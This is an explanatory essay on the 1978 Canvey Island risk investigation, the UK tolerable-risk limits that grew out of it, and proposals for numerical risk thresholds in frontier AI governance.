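# The 1978 Canvey Island report and numerical limits on risk from frontier AI

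## The 1978 investigation and how it estimated the risk

Canvey Island is a low-lying island in the Thames estuary, in Essex. In the 1970s about 33,000 people lived there beside large stores of gas, oil and chemicals, with the refineries of Thurrock a few miles upriver. On 20 June 1978 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, published a study of how likely accidents at these sites were to kill people living nearby, and how many could die at once. Albert Booth, the employment secretary, described it as the first such inquiry in Britain "and probably in the world", according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament. HSE later used the case as the basis for a general limit on accidents with many deaths, which set the maximum chance of an accident that kills 50 people or more at 1 in 5,000 a year. Canvey is a worked example of what it takes to set a numerical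 limit for a hazardous industry, and such limits are now proposed for the risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### The dispute over the refineries

Two oil companies had planning permission for refineries on the west side of the island. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard chemical engineering reference, Occidental began building in 1972 and stopped the next year for a major design review, while United Refineries had not started. The local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, opposed both refineries. On the night of 23 July 1974, he held up Commons business to get the island's hazards on the record, giving what he later called the longest backbench speech for over a century.

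Anthony Crosland, the environment secretary, set up an exploratory public inquiry into whether to revoke United Refineries' permission. The inquiry sat in February and March 1975, and the inspector recommended revocation. One of the assessors also suggested studying all the risks in the area together, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one site would set off another. The government ordered the study and put off the decision on the permission. Braine welcomed the study but resented the delay, and he told the Commons in August 1978 that the investigation had given ministers an excuse to do nothing about revocation until it was over (Hansard, 1978).

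The investigation took two years. HSE began in April 1976, expecting to finish by that December, and gave most of the work to the Safety and Reliability Directorate (SRD) of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. About thirty engineers, chemists and other specialists took part, at a cost that Braine put at £400,000. In December 1977 a minister blamed the slow progress on further discussions with the companies (Hansard 1977). The finished report was firm in some places and hesitant in others, and Braine concluded from this that vested interests had put pressure on the team. The delay is at least consistent with a simpler explanation, that the team needed information only the companies had.

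### From a damaged tank to a yearly frequency

SRD carried out what is now known as a quantified risk assessment, a numerical estimate of how often each kind of accident will happen and how much harm it will do. H.J. Dunster, HSE's deputy director general, explained why a regulator would want one in *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk* (1980). Past accidents are the starting point, but they are a poor guide to disasters that have not happened yet. Toxic and flammable releases had until then killed fairly few people compared with the number they could kill if the wind, the time of day and the location were all unfavourable. Looking only at the worst case doesn't help much either. Dunster pointed out that nobody would let aircraft fly over cities if the size of the possible catastrophe were the only consideration. The assessor therefore needs to consider both the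 likelihood of an accident and its consequences.

The team started by going round the sites and asking what each plant did, what could go wrong there and what would follow. It kept only the large hazards. Five made the list:

- ammonia, a toxic gas that the fertiliser industry stores in bulk as a liquid
- hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic substance present at the Thurrock refineries
- liquefied natural gas (LNG), which the British Gas terminal on the island imported by ship from Algeria
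- liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which can leak, drift as a cloud and then ignite
- flammable liquids in large tanks, which could burst and send burning liquid towards houses

The investigation covered ships, trains, lorries and pipelines as well as fixed plant, but not everyday fumes, which residents had repeatedly complained about. In reply to Braine, the employment minister John Grant quoted the terms of reference (Hansard, 1978). The team was to assess the risks from "any possible major interactions" between installations, which excluded chronic pollution.

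The investigators next estimated how often accidents would happen, how the gas or fire would spread, and who would be in its way. The ammonia sphere at the Fisons fertiliser works in Stanford-le-Hope is a good example because HSE singled it out. An explosion in a nearby process unit throws out a piece of metal, which pierces the sphere. Ammonia escapes, and the weather determines which way it drifts and how quickly it thins out. Whether people in its path die depends on how much they breathe, for how long, and whether they can get away. Estimating the risk requires a number for each of these steps.

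Some invented figures show the arithmetic. Suppose such an explosion happens once in 1,000 years, and one explosion in 50 sends a fragment through the sphere. The chance of a release is then 1 in 50,000 a year, or 20 in a million. If the wind blows towards a particular district a quarter of the time, the chance that the cloud reaches it is 5 in a million a year. If 4,000 people live there and the cloud would kill half of them, a resident's chance of dying from this accident is 2.5 in a million a year, and the chance of an accident that kills 2,000 people is 5 in a million a year.

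Those two results belong to two different measures, and much of the later argument about Canvey turns on keeping them apart. Individual risk is the chance per year that one person in a given place or role is killed by the hazard. To get it for some place $x$, the assessor adds up every accident on the list:

$$R(x)=\sum_i f_i\,p_i(x)$$

Here $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of accident $i$, and $p_i(x)$ is the chance that it kills a person at $x$. Societal risk is the relation between the size of possible accidents and how often they are expected. For that, the assessor picks a number of deaths $N$ and adds the frequencies of all the accidents that would kill at least that many:

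$$F(N)=\sum_{i:\,N_i\ge N} f_i$$

Repeating the sum for 10 deaths, 100, 1,000 and so on gives an FN-curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The curve can only fall or stay level as N grows, since every accident that kills 1,000 people also counts as one that kills 100 or more. Both sums must include a chain reaction, in which fragments from one tank burst the next, as a separate accident with its own frequency. Otherwise the total leaves out the interactions that the 1975 assessor was worried about.

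Some parts of the risk estimate had stronger evidence behind them than others. In December 1984, six years after the first report, A.C. Barrell of HSE's major hazards unit called the Canvey reports "seminal" in *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, then listed what HSE still could not do well. Researchers had studied the physical consequences of a release most thoroughly. Failure rates for equipment were still "scarce and unreliable", databases on human error were at an early stage at best, and the response of the human body to toxic gas was very uncertain. SRD's 1978 estimates of how often a vessel or valve would fail must therefore have rested heavily on judgement.

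The work HSE listed under the most important remaining uncertainties included an analysis of a fragment penetrating the Fisons sphere, a special study of a railway accident close by, and a check on how the ammonia plants at Fisons and Shell could isolate a leak. HSE expected the firms to do most of this work, but according to a passage of the report that Braine read to the House, none of the companies in the area had tried systematically to identify and document the few events that could cause serious accidents among people outside the sites. New regulations, then in draft, would require five of them (British Gas, Mobil, Calor Gas, Shell and Fisons) to carry out hazard surveys, which none of the five had completed.

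### The results

Dunster published the main results in two tables, in millionths per year. The table below combines them and adds the same figures as rounded odds. "Improved" means after the changes HSE identified during the study, such as higher containment walls around tank farms and water sprays to catch escaping hydrogen fluoride.

| Yearly risk | Plants included | Initially | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
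| One person in the vicinity killed | Existing | 530 in a million (1 in 1,900) | 130 in a million (1 in 7,700) |
| One person in the vicinity killed | Existing and proposed | 920 in a million (1 in 1,100) | 140 in a million (1 in 7,100) |
| Accident with more than 1,500 deaths | Existing | 1,700 in a million (1 in 590) | 300 in a million (1 in 3,300) |
| Accident with more than 1,500 deaths | Existing and proposed | 2,910 in a million (1 in 340) | 400 in a million (1 in 2,500) |

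The lower two rows are single points on FN-curves, all read off at the same number of deaths. They show the chance of an accident that kills many people, which the individual figures don't. If all 33,000 islanders ran a risk of 530 in a million, the long-run average would be about 17 deaths a year. But HSE's experts thought the most likely outcome was that the plants would never hurt anyone beyond their boundaries. That average comes almost entirely from rare accidents that kill a great many people. On the initial figures, the chance of such an accident was about 1 in 590 a year.

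Later documents sometimes give the Canvey results as "casualties", a word that can include the injured. The junior environment minister Guy Barnett used it in 1978, when he told the Commons that the team had estimated numbers of casualties, and Dunster uses it too when discussing the uncertainty. But Dunster's table is headed "Deaths", and he describes the quantity behind it as the probability of events that cause multiple fatalities. He was HSE's second most senior official, writing about HSE's own study, so "deaths" is the better reading. If the underlying counts did include some injured survivors, the true frequency of events causing more than 1,500 deaths would be lower than the table shows.

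The officials gave slightly different accounts of the estimates' aim. Barnett said that HSE had asked the team to err on the side of pessimism. Dunster said the estimates were as realistic as possible, though some pessimism was almost certain to creep in. He thought it hard to argue that the pessimism came to more than a factor of 10 in either the probabilities or the numbers of casualties. Correcting for a full factor of 10 would reduce the 1 in 590 probability to 1 in 5,900, or an estimate of 1,500 deaths to 150. Dunster gave no figure for how far the estimates might be too low, which is an odd omission because the failure data were so thin and some of the most worrying scenarios were still awaiting analysis.

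A factor of 10 is also larger than any of the improvements in the table, which cut the risks by factors of roughly four to seven. But if the team overestimated how often a tank bursts, the same mistake affects the estimates for both before and after the taller wall went up, so much of the error cancels when they are compared. The before-and-after ratios are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures, but checking a risk against a limit requires the absolute figures.

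HSE concluded that the risks as first assessed had to be reduced, and that once they were, neither the existing installations nor the proposed ones would be dangerous enough for it to advise against them. HSE had no stated level of risk that separated acceptable from unacceptable. In 1980 Dunster was still writing that HSE had proposed no quantitative criteria for accepting risks and dealt with most situations case by case.

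### Braine's objections

On 26 June 1978 the report's authors met about a thousand residents at a public meeting and, in Braine's words to the prime minister, "totally failed to convince them". Braine raised the case in the Commons on 3 August, and Barnett replied for the government.

Braine's sharpest criticism was that the report averaged risk over too large an area. The study area was nine miles long and up to two and a half miles wide, and according to the report people in it were about three times more at risk than people elsewhere in the country. Braine said a child could see that a family living next door to the gas terminal was in far more danger than that, perhaps ten times more. He asked HSE for a fresh assessment of the people closest to the plants. Barnett answered that the team had assessed specific regions, five of them on Canvey and all comparatively close to the island's three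 installations. Braine did not think this answered his criticism and raised it again before the debate closed. Both had a case. The method can give an individual risk for any location, represented by $x$ in the formula, and SRD had used it for several. But the single headline figure doesn't show the risk to a resident next to the terminal.

The government had less to offer on evacuation. The two roads off the island met at a single roundabout downwind of Thurrock, so a gas cloud could close both. Braine accused HSE of ignoring how people would behave in a disaster. He said the report's only advice for most of its scenarios was to stay indoors and shut the windows, and he asked who would have time to issue the warning. Barnett replied that HSE had suggested the responsible authorities study the team's findings when considering another road, and that discussions on that and on emergency planning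 had begun. He did not answer the question about warning time. Barrell's 1984 paper largely supports Braine's criticism. Barrell wrote that escape has an important effect on how many people die, and that HSE was still unable to model it with any precision. He added that during a long release, the room in which people shelter can become steadily more dangerous.

Braine also objected to the refineries. He called it a "lunatic conclusion" to tell an endangered community that its risks could fall by half or three-quarters and then to let in two new hazards. Barnett stressed that HSE had no objection provided that the companies built to its requirements, which included a new pipeline for moving LPG and a water spray system at the Occidental refinery. The planning decision was not HSE's to make.

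Dunster's figures can be used to check both sides' claims, but the result depends on the baseline. Individual risk falls from 530 in a million for the complex as the team found it to 140 for the improved complex with the new plants added. But Barnett had told the House that HSE could require the improvements to existing plants under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, whether or not anyone built a refinery. The fair comparison is therefore between the improved complex with and without the proposed plants. On that basis, the new plants raise individual risk from 130 to 140, a difference far too small for the method to detect, and raise the chance of more than 1,500 deaths by a third, from 300 to 400. No published criterion existed to settle whether that increase was insignificant, as HSE could claim, or intolerable, as Braine could.

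Braine did know of a criterion in the United States, where the Federal Power Commission had turned down an LNG site on grounds that he claimed would shut the Canvey terminal "tomorrow" if Britain adopted them. The terminal accounted for about a third of the risk from the existing plants, and HSE itself had serious doubts about keeping so much liquefied gas there. Braine had also noticed that the report had no appendix 10. Grant explained, in Hansard (1978), that an early draft had included a British Gas paper on the hazards of LNG, that HSE had decided it was not appropriate for the final version, and that by then it was too late to renumber the other appendices. Braine obtained the paper, in which British Gas argued that LNG could not take part in an unconfined explosion. Leaving out a company's defence of its own terminal was a minor matter, but it did not help build trust on the island.

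He had more reason to complain about the follow-up. Grant confirmed in a July answer that HSE had set no time limit for the recommended works (Hansard, 1978). When asked for a yearly safety audit, Grant instead promised continuing review and priority inspections. In the more than three years that followed, HSE served three enforcement notices, all on one installation, and began one prosecution (Hansard, 1981).

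### The second report and the end of the refineries

Criticism from outside Parliament centred on the method and the size of the risks. An analysis of the report by the consultants Cremer & Warner was published in 1980 (cited in Cohen and Davies, *The Wider Implications of the Canvey Island Study*, 1984). HSE commissioned further work and in 1981 published *Canvey: A Second Report*, which used a revised method and estimated risks that were "rather lower" (*Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*). The lower estimates are consistent with Dunster's belief that the first ones were pessimistic. But HSE had changed the calculation as well as re-examining the plants, so the drop does not measure how much safer the island had become in three years.

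By then the commercial case for the refineries had weakened. British refineries were running at 67 per cent of capacity in 1978, and just before the August debate Occidental deferred its project indefinitely and told the government that it meant to withdraw its planning appeal. United Refineries still wanted to build, so the environment secretary reopened the 1975 inquiry to let both sides argue over HSE's findings. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Oil refineries in Canvey Island and Thurrock area* (2011) catalogues the prime minister's papers on what followed. Downing Street was still answering local protests about the Occidental site in October 1980. In March 1981 Michael Heseltine, by then environment secretary, sent Margaret Thatcher his proposed response to the inspector's new report. Two weeks later his office wrote to Downing Street about the announcement of a full inquiry into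 the risks from installations on the island. That inquiry concerned the existing British Gas terminal, and neither refinery ever opened.

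## How the Canvey figures became a limit on tolerable risk

In 1980 HSE still had no numerical criteria for accepting a risk. The pressure for numbers came from public inquiries into nuclear power stations. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear stations was tolerable for individuals and for society. He thought that such judgements should be based on public opinion, and that the public had too little information to form an opinion. HSE published a first version of the guidelines in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after Michael Barnes had held another inquiry into a station at Hinkley Point.

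The revised version, HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), explains its choice of the word "tolerable". To tolerate a risk is to live with it for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it, and to keep reviewing it and reducing it where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people take "pretty well as it is". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still treats the idea of tolerability as central to its decisions.

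### Three regions of risk

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) extended the nuclear scheme to every workplace hazard. It divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the broadly acceptable region, HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions in risk. The tolerable region lies between them, and a risk belongs there only if the operator has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.

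For the risk to one person, HSE put numbers on the boundaries.

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death | Comparison HSE used |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| Unacceptable for the public | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times stricter than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| Broadly acceptable for both | 1 in a million | About the risk of being electrocuted at home |

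Barnes had wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living near Hinkley Point. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general and made his figure the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could meet it. By 2001 HSE was saying that the upper limits "rarely bite". The death rate in construction, for example, was 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000.

The public limit would have affected Canvey, though. The 1978 estimate of individual risk there was over five times the limit before the improvements and 30 per cent above it afterwards. The lower estimates of 1981 may have eliminated that 30 per cent excess, which is in any case far smaller than the error in the method.

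### The duty to go on reducing risk

Even when a risk is below the limit, British law requires the operator to reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An operator may refuse a safety measure only by proving a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The operator's ability to pay is irrelevant.

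Most cases don't need a calculation. HSE starts from good practice, such as approved codes and industry standards, and expects operators to meet it regardless of their risk estimates. Where a calculation is needed, HSE compares the cost of a measure with the money value of the deaths it would prevent. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites, put that value at about £1.65 million per death in 2008. Operators must pay for a measure even if it costs more than the benefit is worth, up to some multiple of the benefit that rises with the level of risk. The inspectors' guidance mentions 10 as a suggested maximum and says it is unclear how the multiple should change below that. The courts had set no figure by 1992, and neither HSE nor industry had asked them to.

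Suppose a plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of an accident that would kill 20 people. A new shut-off system would cut the annual chance to 1 in 10,000 for the plant's remaining 25 years. It would prevent 20 × 0.0004 × 25 = 0.2 deaths on average, a benefit valued at £330,000, but it costs £2 million, or six times the benefit. If the plant is close to the intolerable limit and the multiple is 10, the operator must pay up to 10 times the benefit, or £3.3 million, and has to install the system. If the risk is low enough for a multiple of 2, the operator can refuse.

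This test is now under challenge. In the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, John Fingleton told the prime minister that risk aversion was one of the main regulatory causes of cost and delay in the nuclear sector. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. The firm linked the proposal to *Quantum v Baker*, in which a judge had called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the taskforce also said that the government, not individual regulators, must define the national standard for tolerable risk. In November 2025 the prime minister accepted all the recommendations in principle and promised to implement them within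 two years, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*.

### One frequency, three sizes of accident

A limit on societal risk needs two numbers, a frequency and a size of accident. HSE took the frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year, from Canvey and settled on it early, but the size of accident attached to it changed twice.

In 1992 HSE wrote that the improvements at Canvey had cut the chance of an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. That is lower than either of the improved figures from 1978, so it probably reflects the second Canvey report of 1981. HSE compared it with the specification for the Thames Barrier, which required the chance of a tide overtopping the barrier to be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE concluded from these "rough comparisons" that where society has little choice about a major risk, it wants the chance to be below 1 in 1,000 a year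 and, if possible, below 1 in 5,000.

A committee advising HSE's parent body had by then read Canvey differently. In 1991 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances published a study of the transport of chemicals, fuels and explosives, and needed a way to judge the results. It too started from the second Canvey report, but it placed the just-tolerable point at 500 deaths and 1 in 5,000 a year. To cover accidents of other sizes, it drew a criterion line through that point, meaning a line on an FN graph above which the risk is intolerable. Both axes of the graph are logarithmic, and the committee gave the line a slope of −1:

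$$\log F = \log C - \log N \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F\times N = C$$

Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that the product of frequency and deaths is the same everywhere on such a line. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be ten times as rare. The committee chose not to use a steeper line, which would require the larger accident to be rarer still and so build in a special aversion to large disasters.

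In 2001, HSE kept the same frequency but changed the size of the accident again. It judged the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The table extends all three versions of the limit along a slope of −1 and counts casualties in the 1992 text as deaths.

| Source | Accident tied to 1 in 5,000 a year | F × N | Highest chance of 50 or more deaths | Highest chance of 1,500 or more deaths |
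|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 transport study | 500 deaths | 0.1 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1992 HSE text | More than 1,500 casualties | 0.3 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2001 HSE text | 50 deaths or more | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 150,000 |

The 2001 limit is ten times stricter than the 1991 line for accidents of any size, and thirty times stricter than the 1992 figure. In the paragraphs that set out the limit, HSE gave no reason for the change. It cited the 1991 committee as having endorsed "the limit", although the committee had endorsed the more lenient 1991 line.

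Two features of the 2001 wording might explain some of the difference. HSE applied the limit to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the units that one company controls in one place, while the Canvey estimates covered a whole complex with several owners. HSE also meant the limit particularly for hazards that society has some choice about accepting, and in 1992 it had said that society might reasonably demand a lower risk in such cases. But HSE did not offer either point as an explanation, and neither leads to a factor of exactly ten.

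Oddly, Canvey itself would probably fail this test. In 1978 the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 deaths was 1 in 3,300 even after improvements, and the chance of one with 50 or more deaths must be at least that high. On the later estimate, a 1 in 5,000 chance of 500 deaths, the complex would only just pass, and only if no accident there could kill between 50 and 499 people. Dividing the total risk between the companies might bring each of them under the limit, but people on the island were exposed to all of it.

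### Local limits and national totals

The 1991 committee also had to deal with a risk that was spread across the country. A limit for one place doesn't determine how many such places there should be. Williamson, HSE's chief inspector of explosives, described the committee's solution in *Risks from the Transport of Explosives* (1992).

The line through the Canvey point became the local limit. Any risk above it was intolerable if concentrated in one locality, and a parallel line a thousand times lower marked negligible risk. The committee then worked out the risk at Canvey per tonne of dangerous cargo and multiplied it by the tonnage each other port handled. This gave each port a "scrutiny level", at which its risk per tonne equalled Canvey's. A port handling a tenth of Canvey's tonnage would reach its scrutiny level at a tenth of the local limit, and regulators would then check with special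 care that it had taken every reasonable precaution. For a port busier than Canvey, the scrutiny level was above the local limit and so had no use.

Multiplying by the tonnage for all of Britain gave a national scrutiny level. The committee could not decide whether this or any other figure should count as a national limit. It found none of the risks it studied intolerable and few negligible. It concluded that the national risks from moving explosives by road and rail needed to be reduced.

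HSE faced the same difficulty with nuclear power. In 1992 it estimated that a programme of 20 to 50 modern reactors would have about the same chance as Canvey of killing some hundreds of people. It agreed that society must have some maximum number of reactors it would tolerate, but said it could not specify that number from current risk estimates, and used a limit for each plant instead. So neither body produced a binding limit on the total.

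### What the Canvey decision can support

According to HSE, ministers deemed the risk at Canvey, after improvements, to be "just tolerable", though the word "just" is HSE's interpretation. Ministers allowed an existing complex to carry on, with its jobs and gas supplies, on condition that the companies made it safer. They did not choose a frequency or a number of deaths. Their decision suggests that they preferred the remaining risk to the consequences of closure, but we can't infer from it whether they would have closed the site at twice the risk or approved the same plants on an empty shore.

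HSE also applied the Canvey benchmark to a different kind of case. In 1992 it used Canvey as an example of a risk that society had little choice but to accept. The 2001 limit is meant particularly for cases where there is some choice, and HSE's example is a chemical site that continues to operate next to a housing estate. HSE did take choice into account when it advised on new housing near hazardous plants. It used much stricter figures there because stopping a development before it is built is relatively cheap. It set the upper bound at a 10 in a million chance per year of a "dangerous dose" of gas, heat or blast, which is enough to kill susceptible people and to injure or severely distress most others.

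The best argument for using Canvey is that no comparable British site had been examined so much. The 1991 committee relied on this, and Williamson described the assessment as the "most searching" of its kind, both technically and politically. Other sites handling similar substances could reasonably draw on it. But the people who bore the risk had not agreed to it, and HSE did not claim much precision for the result. HSE called its criteria "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", and warned that the Canvey limit might not be valid for very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

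### The sites above the limit

Regulations that took effect in 1999, known as COMAH (Control of Major Accident Hazards), required operators of the largest hazardous sites to report how likely major accidents were and how many people they could affect. HSE later used these reports to estimate the societal risk around some 1,400 sites. O'Donnell (2009), writing from inside HSE, reported in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use* that about 50 of the sites exceeded HSE's guideline, because an accident harming 50 or more people was more likely than once in 5,000 years.

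In a 2007 government consultation, a large majority of respondents wanted societal risk to count in both site safety and planning decisions. HSE ran trials with three local planning authorities, covering seven sites, and hoped to introduce a new policy in 2010 or 2011 if other departments agreed. Nearly a decade later, the government had still not decided how to do this, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018). The chemical industry had objected that overly strict criteria would put British firms at a disadvantage abroad.

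Meanwhile HSE had told its inspectors, in its guidance on ALARP, that its policy was "not to enforce risk reduction for risks which are purely societally based". Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and might make bigger ones when old plant needed replacing. The guidance also labelled the top region of its scale "uncomfortably high" instead of "intolerable". Stanley and colleagues suspect that the softer label reflects the decision not to enforce. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance.

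Societal risk still had some influence through ALARP. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* told assessors that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of many deaths at once, so a site above the line could face pressure to spend more on safety. But in 2001 HSE had said it would rule out activities in the unacceptable region as a matter of principle, which is much stricter than asking for voluntary improvements.

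### The argument over criterion lines

Some critics object to using such lines at all. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued that the lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They preferred a rule from statistical decision theory: minimise the "expected disutility", or average harm, from accidents.

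Two invented examples show how a limit line can mislead. Suppose the only possible accident at one plant would kill 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years on average. The plant breaches the 2001 limit, although its average toll is only 0.0125 deaths a year. Another plant, whose FN-curve runs exactly along the 2001 line from one death to 1,000, passes even though its average toll is about 0.075 deaths a year, six times as high. The result can also depend on who owns the site. A company whose site has a 1 in 3,000 chance a year of killing 50 people fails the test. If it sells half the site, and each half has a 1 in 6,000 chance a year of killing 50 people, both owners pass, although the neighbours are no safer.

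Averages have problems too. To compare all the harm from a major accident, regulators need agreed values for deaths, lost land and political disruption, and in 1992 HSE said that Britain was far from having them. A rule that only minimises harm or weighs it against cost also sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any risk to the people living nearby. In 2001 HSE defended FN-curves modestly, saying that they had drawbacks but that "in the absence of much else" they had been helpful "if used sensibly". O'Donnell went further, calling them the generally accepted way to present societal risk and listing no significant disadvantages. He mentioned the kind of objection that Evans and Verlander had raised but thought that a 1998 paper by I.L. Hirst had dealt with it. The examples above suggest that O'Donnell's view was too generous. A line is a reasonable way to choose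 sites for closer study, but a poor way to rank them or to decide whether they are acceptable.

Research on public attitudes has at least supported the slope. In 1992 HSE treated society's extra aversion to accidents with many deaths as known, but the reviews that O'Donnell summarised found little evidence that the number of deaths alone causes it. People seem to react more to dread, blame and what an accident suggests about future dangers. HSE's guidance for inspectors accordingly dropped the extra weighting for large accidents and made the average number of deaths per year the preferred measure for ALARP decisions. This is close to what Evans and Verlander had recommended, although HSE still calculated the upper boundary from the 2001 limit of 50 deaths.

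## Proposals for numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI

HSE's limit on multiple deaths combines the size of an accident with its yearly probability. Few current limits on frontier AI have that form. Regulators and companies mostly limit things that are easier to measure and treat them as signs of risk.

### Compute, capability and risk

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure. The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

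A capability threshold is a limit defined by what an AI model can do, such as helping someone with a science degree make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

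The compute used to train a model roughly indicates its capability. Capability is a better indicator of risk than compute is, but it is still imperfect, because two models with the same abilities can carry very different risks depending on how many people want to misuse them, who has access and how well society has prepared.

According to the *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, company policies usually work in two steps. The company first checks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the company then decides whether its safeguards make release or further training acceptable. A numerical risk threshold would define how much risk is acceptable.

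### How a risk threshold would work

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI made the first full case for AI risk thresholds and described two ways a company could use them. It could apply a threshold directly by estimating the risk before a large training run or a release, then adding any safeguards needed to bring the estimate below the threshold. Most industries that have risk thresholds use them this way. A company could also use a risk threshold indirectly, to help set its capability thresholds.

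Some invented figures show how the indirect method works. Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more. It estimates that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. A model that could guide them through certain laboratory steps would raise each group's chance to 5 in 100,000. The model would add 20 × 4 in 100,000, or 8 in 10,000 a year, which is eight times the limit. If safeguards kept 90 per cent of the groups from getting this help, the added risk would fall to 0.8 in 10,000, just under the limit. The company would therefore make the ability to guide people through those steps a capability threshold, and any model that crossed it would need safeguards at least that effective. Its staff would then only need to test for the ability and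 check the safeguards.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, for instance when few attackers could get access to the model.

A risk threshold must specify which hazards and what period it covers. A limit on one kind of accident should be stricter than a limit on all kinds together. American rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, but these limits were later replaced with a single limit of 100 in a million. A limit on harm within 12 months would not cover harm from a weapon that takes years to develop.

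Where a danger already exists without AI, as with cyberattacks, the proposal would usually limit the increase that AI causes. The limit would be in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. But the baseline for measuring the increase is unclear. If each company includes its rivals' models in the baseline, all of them can behave recklessly and still claim to add little risk. The proposed refineries at Canvey raised a similar problem, because their extra risk looked small beside that of the existing complex.

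### The arguments for and against

The main attraction of a risk threshold is that it addresses harm directly. A company that relies on capability thresholds alone may be testing for harmless abilities, or may unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. If it measured both risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, it could hold them to the same standard, although Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would allow this even without a threshold. A threshold also gives the company a reason to act on its estimates. And it leaves the choice of safeguards open, which is useful because any measure that regulators prescribe may soon be out of date.

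Another argument is that a limit fixed in advance stops a company from looking at an estimate and deciding that the risk was acceptable all along. But a company that can't adjust the limit has more reason to adjust the estimate. The paper lists this among the objections and suggests that regulators check the estimates or make their own, and that companies ask separate assessors about each step of an attack. This problem was smaller at Canvey, because HSE commissioned the estimates and the companies had no numerical limit to meet.

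The most serious objection is that AI risks are hard to estimate. Some people also object that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless uses that its developer cannot foresee and should not have to answer for. Koessler and colleagues think this is a reason to narrow the threshold's scope, perhaps to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company could be held accountable. The remaining difficulty is moral, because someone has to decide how much a life is worth, how to weigh harms against benefits and how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

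They conclude that companies should for now rely mainly on capability thresholds, using risk thresholds to help set them. Even in that role, a risk threshold should inform decisions without determining them. Crossing one might oblige a company to run more tests, or to tell its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found this arrangement in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that their products are safe enough.

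### The British figures in AI papers

Koessler and colleagues quoted the two British limits on individual risk, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, as ONR applies them to nuclear sites, but did not propose a number for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats both figures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) puts the most risk that industry routinely accepts from one source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a single death.

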